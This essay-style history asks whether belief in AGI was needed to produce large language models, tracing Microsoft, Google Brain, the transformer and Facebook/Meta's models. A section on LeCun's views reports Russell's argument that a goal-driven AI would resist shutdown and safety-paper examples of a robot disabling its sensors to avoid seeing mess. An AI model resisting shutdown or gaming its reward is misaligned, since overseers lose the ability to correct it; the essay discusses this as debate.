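*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) described Microsoft's attempt to copy BERT, a language model that Google had published the year before, whose larger version had 340 million parameters. Although Microsoft had Google's design, it needed about six months to train the model because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had meanwhile put similar models into its products. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft used to compare itself with competitors, and Gmail's sentence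 autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

All the product improvements he mentioned were Google's. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have seen Google Search improve and would still have wanted larger language models. This is good evidence that competition was pushing firms toward such models by 2019, before GPT-3, and that they didn't need to believe in AGI to want them.

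Some of the email supports the opposite conclusion. Scott grouped OpenAI with DeepMind and Google Brain, and thought the scale of their ambition was driving improvements in everything from data centres to chips. He had been dismissive while these laboratories competed at what he called "game-playing" stunts, but changed his mind when they used the systems built for that work to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Two of the three laboratories had rationalist ties, so AGI enthusiasts may have helped to create the lead that worried him. Google also had commercial reasons to build such systems. In 2016, Wu and colleagues were already running their translator on Google's own AI chips to make it faster.

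The email also suggests that a rich company with a commercial motive might not have built GPT-3 quickly. Microsoft had money, a search engine and able researchers, but Scott wrote that the core deep learning groups within its product teams were very small and that their ambitions had "been constrained". He expected them to need time to learn how to work at scale even if they got more resources. GPT-3, which OpenAI published a year later, had about 500 times as many parameters as the model that had taken Microsoft six months to train.

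Scott's email is more believable than a press release because he wasn't writing for the public. But he was arguing for spending money, and a wide gap with Google helped his case. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, the same day, calling it a very good explanation of why he wanted "to do this". In July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It responded to Google's lead by funding a laboratory that already had the ambition its own teams lacked. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to develop that ambition itself or buy it elsewhere, and by Scott's estimate it was starting years behind.

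### Why today's spending is a poor guide

The largest American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each have sales running at tens of billions of dollars a year. Investors today are paying for more of a product that already has customers. They had more reason to hesitate between 2015 and 2019, when nobody knew whether a general-purpose language model would have any.

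In the simplest case, a project is worth funding if

*p* · *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that it works, *V* is what success would be worth and *C* is the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company in 2018 could train an unusually large language model for $10 million, and that the resulting improvement in its search engine would be worth $100 million. A manager should approve the project only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Somebody who sees the same model as a step towards AGI, and values AGI at a trillion dollars, should approve it at a chance of one in 100,000.

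ChatGPT raised ordinary managers' estimates of both *p* and *V*, so their enthusiasm in 2026 isn't evidence of what they would have funded in 2018. The deals of 2012 to 2015 are better evidence because the buyers didn't know how machine learning would develop. But they were mostly paying for skills with known uses, such as recognising speech and photographs.

### Narrow tools or general models

People who think that belief in AGI was necessary can grant that demand for machine learning was enormous, because on their view the profit was in narrow tools. A company that wants more clicks on advertisements needs a program that predicts clicks, and it gains nothing obvious if the program can also write a sonnet. They think only someone aiming at AGI would pay for a model that does many different things, especially while it does most of them worse than a specialised program.

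Investors' early reactions support this. Mallaby told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that when Hassabis sought money in London, one self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader. Attitudes were still divided a decade later, when Chris Nicholson, co-founder of the AI company Pathmind, told Fortune that AGI was "a kind of religious argument" in Silicon Valley between believers and everyone else. The small groups inside Microsoft's product teams also support this, since each team had its own product to improve.

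Language is where this argument is weakest. Google's 2016 translator calculated the probability of a translation *Y* of a sentence *X* as

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *X*) · *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) · *P*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *X*) · …,

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the successive word fragments of the translation. At each step the network predicts the next fragment from the fragments so far and the original sentence. Without *X*, this is the formula for a large language model. A neural translator is already a language model with a second text to consult.

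Good translation also requires knowing much more than words. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the French for "it" must be masculine, because it refers to the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase and must be feminine. Choosing the right gender requires some understanding of how objects fit inside one another. A company that keeps reducing its translation errors will eventually have to deal with thousands of such facts, as will one that wants its search engine to answer questions. Wu and colleagues also used the same design for many language pairs without adapting it to each, a modest step from specialised tools towards a general one.

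Ordinary products gave companies a reason to want models that understood language broadly, but much less reason to build enormous ones, because a free service has to answer a huge number of requests quickly and cheaply. Wu and colleagues noted that the cost of neural translation had held back its use in products, and they reduced the precision of the arithmetic to speed up their own system. GPT-3 needs roughly 500 times as much computation per word fragment as a model the size of the larger BERT. If the price of computation halves every one to two years, a company unwilling to pay more per request would have to wait 9 to 18 years to move from the smaller model to GPT-3.

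Few companies would have waited that long. A company could have built a large model and used its output to train a smaller one, or charged businesses for each use. It could also have built one just to see what it would do, as Google did with its cat-detecting network in 2012.

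## Google Brain from 2011 to the transformer and after

Google Brain, which built the cat-detecting network, is the strongest example of a frontier lab that arose independently of the rationalist community. The team started in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind and four years before OpenAI was founded. By 2017, people in and around the team had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model.

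Google Brain began informally, with a neural network experiment called Project Marvin, after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor consulting for Google, had helped set it up, and Google X paid for it. According to The New York Times, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, ran into Ng in an office kitchen early in 2011 and heard about the project. Dean gave it his "20 percent" time, the part of the week Google employees could spend on work outside their main jobs. He soon suggested adding Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience.

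### The founders' reasons

Of the three, Ng came closest to having AGI as a goal. He was drawn to the hypothesis that much of human intelligence comes from a single learning algorithm, which the brain applies to sight, sound and touch. The inventor Jeff Hawkins had popularised a version of this in *On Intelligence* (2004). In one experiment that supported it, neuroscientists rerouted signals from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part learned to process images. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can find the one algorithm and feed it different data instead of developing separate theories of vision and language. Ng therefore had a route to general intelligence in mind that didn't draw on Yudkowsky's ideas. He also had no sympathy for Yudkowsky's fears, and later compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation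 on Mars.

Dean (2022) recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that as a student in 1990 he already thought neural networks were the right way to build intelligent machines and only needed more computing power. He wrote his undergraduate thesis on training one network with many processors at once, and hoped that 64 would be enough. He now estimates that he needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. In a profile by Yang (2012), Dean called it "ironic" that his work at Google had brought him back to the subject of his thesis.

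In *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, Corrado described a three-person project exploring large-scale neural network training. He listed the team's aims as software, research and real products, and said it was not trying to simulate a brain. In the summary of a Princeton University talk, *Google Strength Neural Networks*, he credited the revival of neural networks more to larger datasets and more computation than to better algorithms.

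None of these motives came from rationalists, but two of the founders wanted to build intelligent machines, and neither started from a business need. So Google Brain is good evidence that ambitious people could get interested in general intelligence from Minsky, Hawkins or an undergraduate course, but weaker evidence that commercial demand alone would have been enough.

### The cat experiment

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to recognise faces without being told which pictures contained one. They trained it on one frame from each of ten million YouTube videos. The network had to condense each frame into a shorter description and then rebuild the frame from it, so the frame itself served as the right answer. The network had a billion connections, about a hundred times as many as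 the large networks they compared it with.

The network was too big for one machine, so software called DistBelief spread each copy of it over 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. Five copies trained at once for three days, each on a fifth of the pictures. Each copy fetched the current parameters from a group of central servers, computed a correction from a small batch of pictures, sent it back and carried on without waiting for the other four. Some corrections were slightly out of date by the time they arrived, but one slow machine couldn't hold up the other copies.

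The network's best unit for detecting faces was right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for guessing. The team then retrained the network without any of the training pictures in which a standard program could find a face. Accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, about the same as a simple filter, so the unit had learned from the faces. After further training on labelled photographs, the network chose the right one of 22,000 ImageNet categories 15.8 per cent of the time, a 70 per cent improvement on the previous best.

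In Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) said they wanted to make everyday tools work better and were already applying the approach to speech recognition and language modelling. They also noted that an adult human brain has around 100 trillion connections, which left them "lots of room to grow". They were planning larger networks three and a half years before OpenAI was founded.

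Ng told Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?*, that it would be fantastic if researchers only had to run current algorithms on a larger scale, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". By then Google had moved the project from Google X to the division that ran its search business, which expected to use it for image search, speech and translation.

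### Chips for three minutes of speech

Google Brain's speech team replaced part of the existing recogniser with a neural network and got the largest improvement in quality in twenty years, according to The New York Times. Dean then estimated that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would have to double or triple its computers worldwide.

He presented the estimate to the company's executives, and later told The New York Times that it had "sounded scary", because it would mean new buildings. The alternative was to design a chip that did little except the matrix multiplication in neural networks, and did it less exactly. A network usually gives the same answer whether it multiplies 12.246 by 54.392 or 12 by 54, and circuits for rough multiplication are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Google called the result a tensor processing unit, or TPU. According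 to Dean, the first version was 10 to 100 times better than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day in both speed and work done per watt. It could only run networks that had already been trained, but later versions could also train them, with many chips linked by fast custom connections.

Google started making AI chips because it expected speech recognition to cost too much. Demand for the chips was broad. Fortune (2016) reported that Google Brain had created over 1,000 deep learning projects by 2016, for products such as YouTube, translation and photos. The chips later gave Google computing power for very large language models, and this supply didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about superintelligence.

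### Language models before the transformer

In September 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all then at Google, published a method called sequence-to-sequence learning. One network read a sentence and condensed it into a few thousand numbers, the same count however long the sentence was, and a second network wrote the translation from those numbers. The New York Times reports that the system didn't work very well on sentences longer than about seven words, although the inventors claimed good results on long sentences.

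Two other papers on the same problem came out within about a week, both from academics in Canada and Germany. One, from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, introduced the form of attention that the transformer later built on. It let the network writing the translation use every word of the original, giving more weight to the words that mattered for the next word of the translation. This was a clear case of multiple discovery. The speed surprised Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected the next steps to take at least five more years.

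Turning this into a product took two years of engineering. Mike Schuster took on the work at Google, believing that someone else would if Google didn't. Baidu published its own work on neural translation in July 2015. When Dean and Corrado proposed replacing Google Translate's old system in February 2016, Translate's director guessed it would take three years. Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year, and they did. The new system initially needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The team asked for 2,000 graphics chips and received them ten days later, then used TPUs to make the finished system fast enough. Translate earned Google very little money, but the company needed good translation to compete in countries such as India.

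Some of the same people were also studying language models for their own sake. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Rafal Jozefowicz, Vinyals, Schuster, Noam Shazeer and Yonghui Wu (2016) trained large recurrent networks to predict the next word in news stories. Their best single model, with about a billion parameters, reduced perplexity from the previous best of 51.3 to 30.0, which means roughly that it was as unsure of the next word as a person choosing among 30 equally likely words instead of 51. They also pointed out that a language model trained on film subtitles could answer simple questions about the colours of objects and facts about people. OpenAI was two months old when this paper appeared, so researchers at Google were already discussing, without its help, the idea that next-word prediction teaches a network about the world.

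In January 2017 Shazeer, Hinton, Dean and four colleagues went much further and built networks with up to 137 billion parameters, nearly four-fifths as many as GPT-3 had three years later. Most of the parameters belonged to thousands of small networks called experts, and another small network picked a few experts for each word, a design known as a mixture of experts. Because the other experts were idle, the computation per word stayed close to that of a far smaller model, and the team was much further from GPT-3 than the parameter count suggests. Results improved up to 68 billion parameters and got worse at 137 billion. Still, a group at a search company was willing to try very large language models before the transformer existed.

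### How the transformer works

The transformer came from an effort to remove a bottleneck in translation. A recurrent network has to update its running summary of the text one word at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the running summary and used only attention to relate words to one another. In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", a network has to connect "it" with the animal to represent "it" well. The transformer calculates three lists of numbers for every word, called its query, key and value. It multiplies the query for "it" by each word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that word.

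Suppose, with invented numbers, that "animal" scores 4, "street" scores 2 and the other nine words score 0. The network raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "animal" a weight of 77 per cent, "street" 10 per cent and each of the others 1.4 per cent. It then adds up all the words' values in these proportions. The new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the animal. For all the words together, the calculation is

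Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*,

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, softmax is the step that turns scores into weights, and *d* is the length of each query. Vaswani's team used queries of 64 numbers. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, the scores will typically be about 8 in size, and a word with a lead of 8 gets about 3,000 times the weight of its rival. Training then has almost no effect on the weights, so the team divides every score by 8 to keep them moderate.

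Each layer runs eight of these calculations side by side, with different learned queries and keys, so one can follow grammar while another follows what a pronoun refers to. The translations were clearly worse with only one calculation per layer. Google Research's *Transformer* compares the sentence above with a version in which the street was too wide. In French, "it" takes a different gender in each case. The transformer translated both correctly, while the version of Google Translate then in use did not.

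The calculations for all the words can run at the same time, so a chip can process a whole sentence in a few large matrix multiplications. During training, this also works for the half of the network that writes the translation, because the correct translation is already known. The network can predict the tenth word from the correct first nine while it predicts the eleventh from the correct first ten, as long as the program hides the later words from each prediction. Once trained, the model still has to write new translations one word at a time.

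Attention also takes less computation than recurrence for ordinary sentences. For a text of *n* words, an attention layer needs roughly *n*² · *d* operations, where *d* is now the number of values that represent each word, and a recurrent layer needs *n* · *d*². With 50 words and 512 values per word, the attention layer needs 1.3 million operations and the recurrent layer 13 million. The advantage disappears once a text is longer than about 512 words.

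The team trained its models on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. Researchers usually score machine translation by BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches human translations, on a scale up to 100. The larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the previous best. The smaller one scored 27.3 with about a seventh of the computation used by Google's 2016 translator, which scored 24.6.

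It is less certain that the transformer beat the best English-to-French translation system of the time. Vaswani and colleagues give its score as 41.8 in their abstract and 41.0 in the main text, and an ensemble of Facebook models had scored 41.29. Either way, the transformer took much less computation to train.

### Who else was close

At that price, thousands of people could afford the computing power needed to invent the transformer. Several groups were working on the same bottleneck. Vaswani and colleagues mention ByteNet, from DeepMind, and a Facebook system that appeared a month before their paper. Both replaced recurrence with convolution, the sliding grid of weights that AlexNet used on photographs. A convolutional network can process all the words at once, but it relates distant words only through a chain of steps that gets longer as the words get farther apart. Researchers elsewhere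 had already used self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to each other, for tasks such as summarising articles, usually alongside a recurrent network.

*Transformers*, a Financial Times history from 2023, similarly traces the invention to earlier work at Google, DeepMind, Facebook and universities in Canada and the United States. It describes the team as a chance gathering of people from different parts of Google. Without that team, somebody would probably have found an equivalent design within a year or two. It could have taken longer, because attention had been available since 2014 without anyone building a translator from it alone, and convolution was working well enough to keep researchers busy.

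The stated aims of the transformer's inventors were ordinary. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, had come to see existing methods for language as patches that wouldn't work at scale. Illia Polosukhin wanted to answer search questions quickly. NVIDIA reports that when the team appeared together years later, they recalled setting out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. Their paper doesn't mention AGI, though research papers don't usually include private hopes. The future work it lists is handling images, audio and video and making text generation less sequential. Shazeer, who joined Google in 2000 according to the interview *AI Transformed*, became one of the company's most enthusiastic advocates of very large language models.

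### Ties to people worried about AI

Google Brain employed people from the wider rationalist network. Dario Amodei worked there from 2015 to 2016, and Chris Olah, another future co-founder of Anthropic, stayed until 2018. In June 2016 they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Paul Christiano and three others. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five practical problems. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision, and one trying to work quickly might knock over a vase that nobody told it to protect. The paper helped make AI safety respectable among machine learning researchers, but it doesn't cover how to build a better language model.

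Amodei had left for OpenAI about a year before the transformer appeared, and Olah mostly studied how to see what neural networks have learned. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, names neither man among its eight authors, in its acknowledgments or in its references. Either could have influenced the work through informal conversation without leaving a record, but there is no sign that he did.

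Ray Kurzweil had closer ties to Yudkowsky's institute, whose Singularity Summit he helped start. Google hired him in December 2012, when Google Brain had been running for more than a year and had already published the cat experiment. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Google Brain* reports that when Kurzweil was asked whether he was working on Dean's artificial brain, he replied that Dean was "one of my collaborators", but it adds that it isn't clear whether he was ever part of the team. Nothing connects him with the transformer either.

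The rationalists' most direct link to the transformer is through DeepMind. "Attention Is All You Need" thanks Nal Kalchbrenner, the lead author of DeepMind's ByteNet, for comments and "inspiration". If DeepMind needed Thiel's money, rationalists had a very small and indirect share in one of the transformer's forerunners. That share probably made little difference, since Kalchbrenner was already studying neural networks for language at Oxford and Facebook was pursuing the same approach as ByteNet. Sutskever had more influence, having co-written five of the forty works the paper cites, but he did that research at Toronto and Google before he joined OpenAI.

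The New York Times reported in 2016 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, believed the company's future depended on something like AGI, which he pictured as a very capable personal assistant. Google had owned DeepMind for almost three years by then, so some of this view may have come from Hassabis. The same article describes Google Brain as a group that didn't expect technology to solve every problem or think it was bound to create apocalyptic ones.

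### From BERT to Gemini

After 2017, Google and OpenAI constantly borrowed from each other, so Google's work is less useful as an independent case. In January 2018, a Google team that included Shazeer kept only the half of the transformer that generates text and trained it to write Wikipedia-style articles. OpenAI used this design for its first GPT model that June and credited the Google team.

Google published BERT four months later. BERT is trained by hiding about 15 per cent of the words in a text and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. This makes it good at interpreting a search query but poor at writing, since a writer has no later words to look at. Its developers made the smaller version the same size as OpenAI's GPT to compare the two. Google had plenty of its own reasons to build BERT, but OpenAI's result was part of what BERT had to beat.

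Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, followed in January 2020. Google trained it on 40 billion words, mostly from public conversations on social media. Human judges checked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, because a reply like "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two measures, and people averaged 86. Its developers compared its size with GPT-2's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Shazeer then argued for building a far larger version in an internal memo titled "Meena Eats the World", which reportedly predicted that language models would one day use most of the world's computing power. So at least one senior person at Google wanted to scale up a chatbot at about the time OpenAI was training GPT-3. GPT-2 was already public by then, but Shazeer had been building giant language models since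 before it existed.

Google did build the larger version. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021, but didn't open it to the public. Shazeer left that year to start a chatbot company, Character.AI, with Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena. PaLM followed in April 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion word fragments of training text. Training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, eight times as many as GPT-3. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own chips. PaLM shows that Google could build such a model without help from any rationalist-linked lab, but it came two years after GPT-3 had shown the effort was worthwhile.

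In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, and Dean became Google's chief scientist, a post he held until 2026. Shazeer returned in 2024 to help lead work on Gemini, the model family Google announced after the merger. Gemini 4 Carbon was third on Artificial Analysis's index in mid-November 2026. Its design goes back to Google Brain, and the lab that built it is led by Hassabis, whom Yudkowsky introduced to Peter Thiel.

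## Facebook AI Research under Yann LeCun

Facebook's laboratory is a cleaner test case than Google's because Facebook discussed buying DeepMind but never owned it. The lab opened in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had trained neural networks to read digits in the 1980s. It had the money, chips and researchers to build very large language models, but built them only after OpenAI had.

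Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff spent part of 2013 considering what would keep the company successful for another ten or twenty years, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*. Facebook already used machine learning to choose the posts in people's News Feeds, but its methods were simple compared with the best neural networks. A few of its engineers had been testing convolutional networks, and Zuckerberg was impressed. He hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had worked on Google Brain's cat experiment, and then tried to recruit LeCun.

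Facebook first asked LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for advice on getting into deep learning. LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that when the company asked whether he would join, he refused to leave NYU or New York and suggested other people. Zuckerberg eventually accepted both conditions. LeCun stayed at NYU as a part-time professor, and Facebook housed the lab just up the street. He recalled that Zuckerberg gave him "carte blanche" to build the best AI research lab in the world.

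Facebook created the lab partly to compete with Google, which had recently used deep learning to let people search their own photographs. The Conversation described the lab as Zuckerberg's response. He went to the conference where Facebook announced it, held a reception for leading researchers the night before, and spent the rest of his time there recruiting. LeCun said that Facebook and Google largely wanted to work out what interests people. He pictured a "digital best friend" that would understand a user's hopes and interests, and suggested that a system could learn which stories to show by treating a click on the "Like" button as its reward.

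LeCun's announcement, reprinted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), gave the lab the long-term goal of "major advances in Artificial Intelligence". He told NYU that he personally wanted to create intelligent machines and understand human intelligence, and thought neither was possible without the other.

LeCun recruited from the academic world he had worked in for decades. Rob Fergus came from NYU to lead vision research. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, became a consultant in 2014. Léon Bottou, who had built neural network software with LeCun in 1987, came from Microsoft in 2015 to lead language research. By then the lab had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in New York, California and Paris. Its aim, money and staff all came from outside the rationalist community.

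### LeCun's case against AI doom

LeCun wanted to build machines as intelligent as people, but he didn't share the rationalists' fear of such machines. In 2013 he said they were "far away" and compared earlier waves of optimism to driving in fog towards a brick wall. Two years later he told Popular Science that it was "completely impossible" for an isolated inventor to produce a working AI that nobody else was close to. He thought even a big company couldn't solve the problem alone.

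If LeCun is right, no one will get far enough ahead to take over the world, and people will have time to notice problems. The narrow gaps between the leading labs in 2026 fit this view, but several companies could still each build a machine they can't control, which is the danger the rationalists describe.

LeCun's best-known argument, made in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. They wrote that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals competing for status, while machines have no such history and will have only the goals their designers give them.

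In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine can resist its owners without wanting power. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Rationalists argue that the same is true of almost any goal, because money, computing power and continued existence help achieve it.

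LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without adding terms to prevent harm. He added that people would correct mistakes as they found them, much as they amend laws. In 2013 he had similarly said that a robot needs some built-in mechanism to tell it that hurting people is bad.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will get the chance to make those corrections. LeCun expects slow progress, with many weak machines to learn from before anyone builds a strong one. Yudkowsky thinks a machine capable enough to reveal a serious mistake might also be capable enough to stop anyone from fixing it.

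LeCun made most of this case in public years after the lab opened. Still, Facebook chose a director who thought human-level AI was far off and showed no sign of fearing it, and he easily attracted well-known researchers. So a capable lab didn't need leaders who believed the rationalists' warnings.

### What Facebook built before GPT-3

PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, is free software for building and training neural networks. It grew out of Torch, an older library that LeCun had helped to develop. Researchers write ordinary code to calculate a network's loss. PyTorch records each operation as the code runs and then does the backpropagation automatically, so researchers don't have to redo the calculus for each new design. OpenAI, which had links to the rationalist community, made PyTorch its standard tool in January 2020 and so relied on work from a lab independent of that community.

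Facebook was also good at training on many chips. In 2017 one of its teams trained an image network on ImageNet in an hour, using 256 graphics chips. Each chip handled a share of the photographs, and the program combined their corrections before updating the parameters. Using more chips meant more photographs per update and therefore fewer updates in total. The team compensated by increasing the step size *η* in proportion, making it 32 times larger when each update used 8,192 photographs instead of the usual 256. The next year, Facebook trained networks on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, nearly twelve times as many as Google had used in 2017, with users' hashtags as the labels.

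In language research, Facebook mostly followed Google. In July 2019 it published RoBERTa, a version of Google's BERT trained longer on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa did much better with nearly the same design, which suggested that Google had stopped training too early. In April 2020 Facebook published BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters. About three-quarters of human judges found it more engaging than Google's Meena.

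All of this counts as independent work, since BERT and Meena came from Google's own researchers. The independence is imperfect because BERT was partly a response to OpenAI's first GPT. BlenderBot is especially useful evidence because it came out a month before GPT-3. It had about 26 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and another 19-fold increase would have matched GPT-3's size.

Facebook's chatbot researchers next gave BlenderBot a long-term memory and let it search the internet, instead of making it larger. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar chatbot from early 2022 had only 2.7 billion parameters. Memory and search were sensible ways to improve a chatbot. The choice also shows that even after GPT-3 had come out, a skilled, well-funded team could decide that a large language model needed something other than more size.

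### LeCun's doubts about language models

LeCun thought that machines lacked common sense. In 2015 he gave the example of a person who picks up a bottle and leaves the room. A listener knows, without being told, that the person probably walked through a door and that the bottle is no longer in the room. LeCun expected machines to learn such things the way children do, by observing the world without anyone labelling it for them. But he admitted that "we don't even have a basic principle on which to build this".

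Predicting the next word turned out to be one such principle, and language models can now easily answer questions about people leaving rooms with bottles. LeCun came to accept that this kind of training works very well for text but still doubted that it would lead to human-level intelligence.

One of his reasons was that text contains little information. In early 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times the text used to train a large language model. He concluded that machines must learn how the physical world works from something like video. The comparison depends on how much of what a child sees is new, since most moments look almost the same as the one before.

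He also argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. If each word fragment has a chance *e* of sending the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* fragments stays right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 1 per cent and *n* at 500, the formula gives less than 1 per cent. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Current models often correct their own errors, so the formula greatly understates the reliability of long answers.

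LeCun's scepticism may have made building a giant language model less attractive to the lab's researchers, but nobody has shown that he blocked such a project. The researchers had a lot of freedom to choose their own subjects, and any of them could have argued for building such a model. LeCun also stopped running the lab in 2018, when he became Facebook's chief AI scientist.

### OPT and LLaMA

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) published OPT-175B, a very clear case of one lab following another. The model had the same number of parameters as GPT-3, and Meta copied most of OpenAI's settings. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their goal was "to replicate the performance and sizes" of OpenAI's models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept its parameters private, so outsiders couldn't study how it worked. Meta gave researchers access to OPT's parameters and published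 the code and a training log.

Training took about two months on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Hardware failures forced the team to restart by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the loss spiked, they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a smaller step size. With no examples in the prompt, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It lagged somewhat behind GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. It was bad at following instructions, and its makers considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

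OPT was cheap for a company of Meta's size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) puts its training at about 809,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $3 an hour. Meta's revenue was over $100 billion a year. Better chips had helped keep the cost down. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper about another open model of similar size, reports that training OPT took 324 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

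Meta published LLaMA in February 2023. DeepMind's 2022 scaling rule had shown how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, but the LLaMA team also wanted a model that needed little computing power to run. Smaller models need less, so it can be worth training one for much longer than under the rule. Under the rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would be trained on about 200 billion tokens (fragments of text). The LLaMA team found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens.

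The last column of the table gives 6 × *N* × *D*, assuming OPT completed its planned training on 300 billion fragments.

| Model | Parameters | Training text, in fragments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |

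LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the computation, and it could run on a single graphics chip. On a broad exam covering subjects from history to science, it scored 46.9 per cent to GPT-3's 43.9. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4, behind Google's PaLM at 69.3. The team trained its models only on publicly available text and shared them with researchers, hoping to "accelerate the development of large language models" and to help people reduce the models' faults.

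LLaMA also followed work at other labs. Touvron and colleagues called GPT-3 a significant breakthrough that led to a series of other large models, and said that DeepMind's scaling rule had inspired their approach. But they were not responding to ChatGPT, because they used 2,048 chips for about five months and so must have started before it came out at the end of November 2022. The paper has only 14 authors, which suggests that a rich company needed few people to match GPT-3 once others had shown how.

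Two of those authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French company Mistral in 2023 with Arthur Mensch, who had worked on the scaling rule at DeepMind. The founders' aims were independent of the rationalists, but Mistral came after other labs and followed their methods.

### Meta changes its aim

Meta was slow to turn its language models into products. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days of complaints about false answers. Most of Meta's spending on language models came after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted one.

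In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta aimed to build general intelligence. He expected the company to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. That was more than 350 times as many chips as the OPT team had used, and each one was considerably faster. In June 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. The unit's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Meta hired others from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The unit therefore got much of its expertise from rationalist-linked labs.

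Fortune (2025) reported in November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start his own company to pursue his vision for the next generation of AI. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* describes a growing rift between LeCun and Zuckerberg before LeCun left, and quotes his complaint that Meta ignored his researchers' new ideas and chose things that were "essentially safe and proved". Large language models were the safe choice by then, though they had been the risky one in 2019, when OpenAI was preparing to build GPT-3.

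The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed in October. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reported that Muse Wonder Full came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models* put it three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys as it launches Muse Wonder* noted that few people had considered Meta a true contender until a few months earlier.

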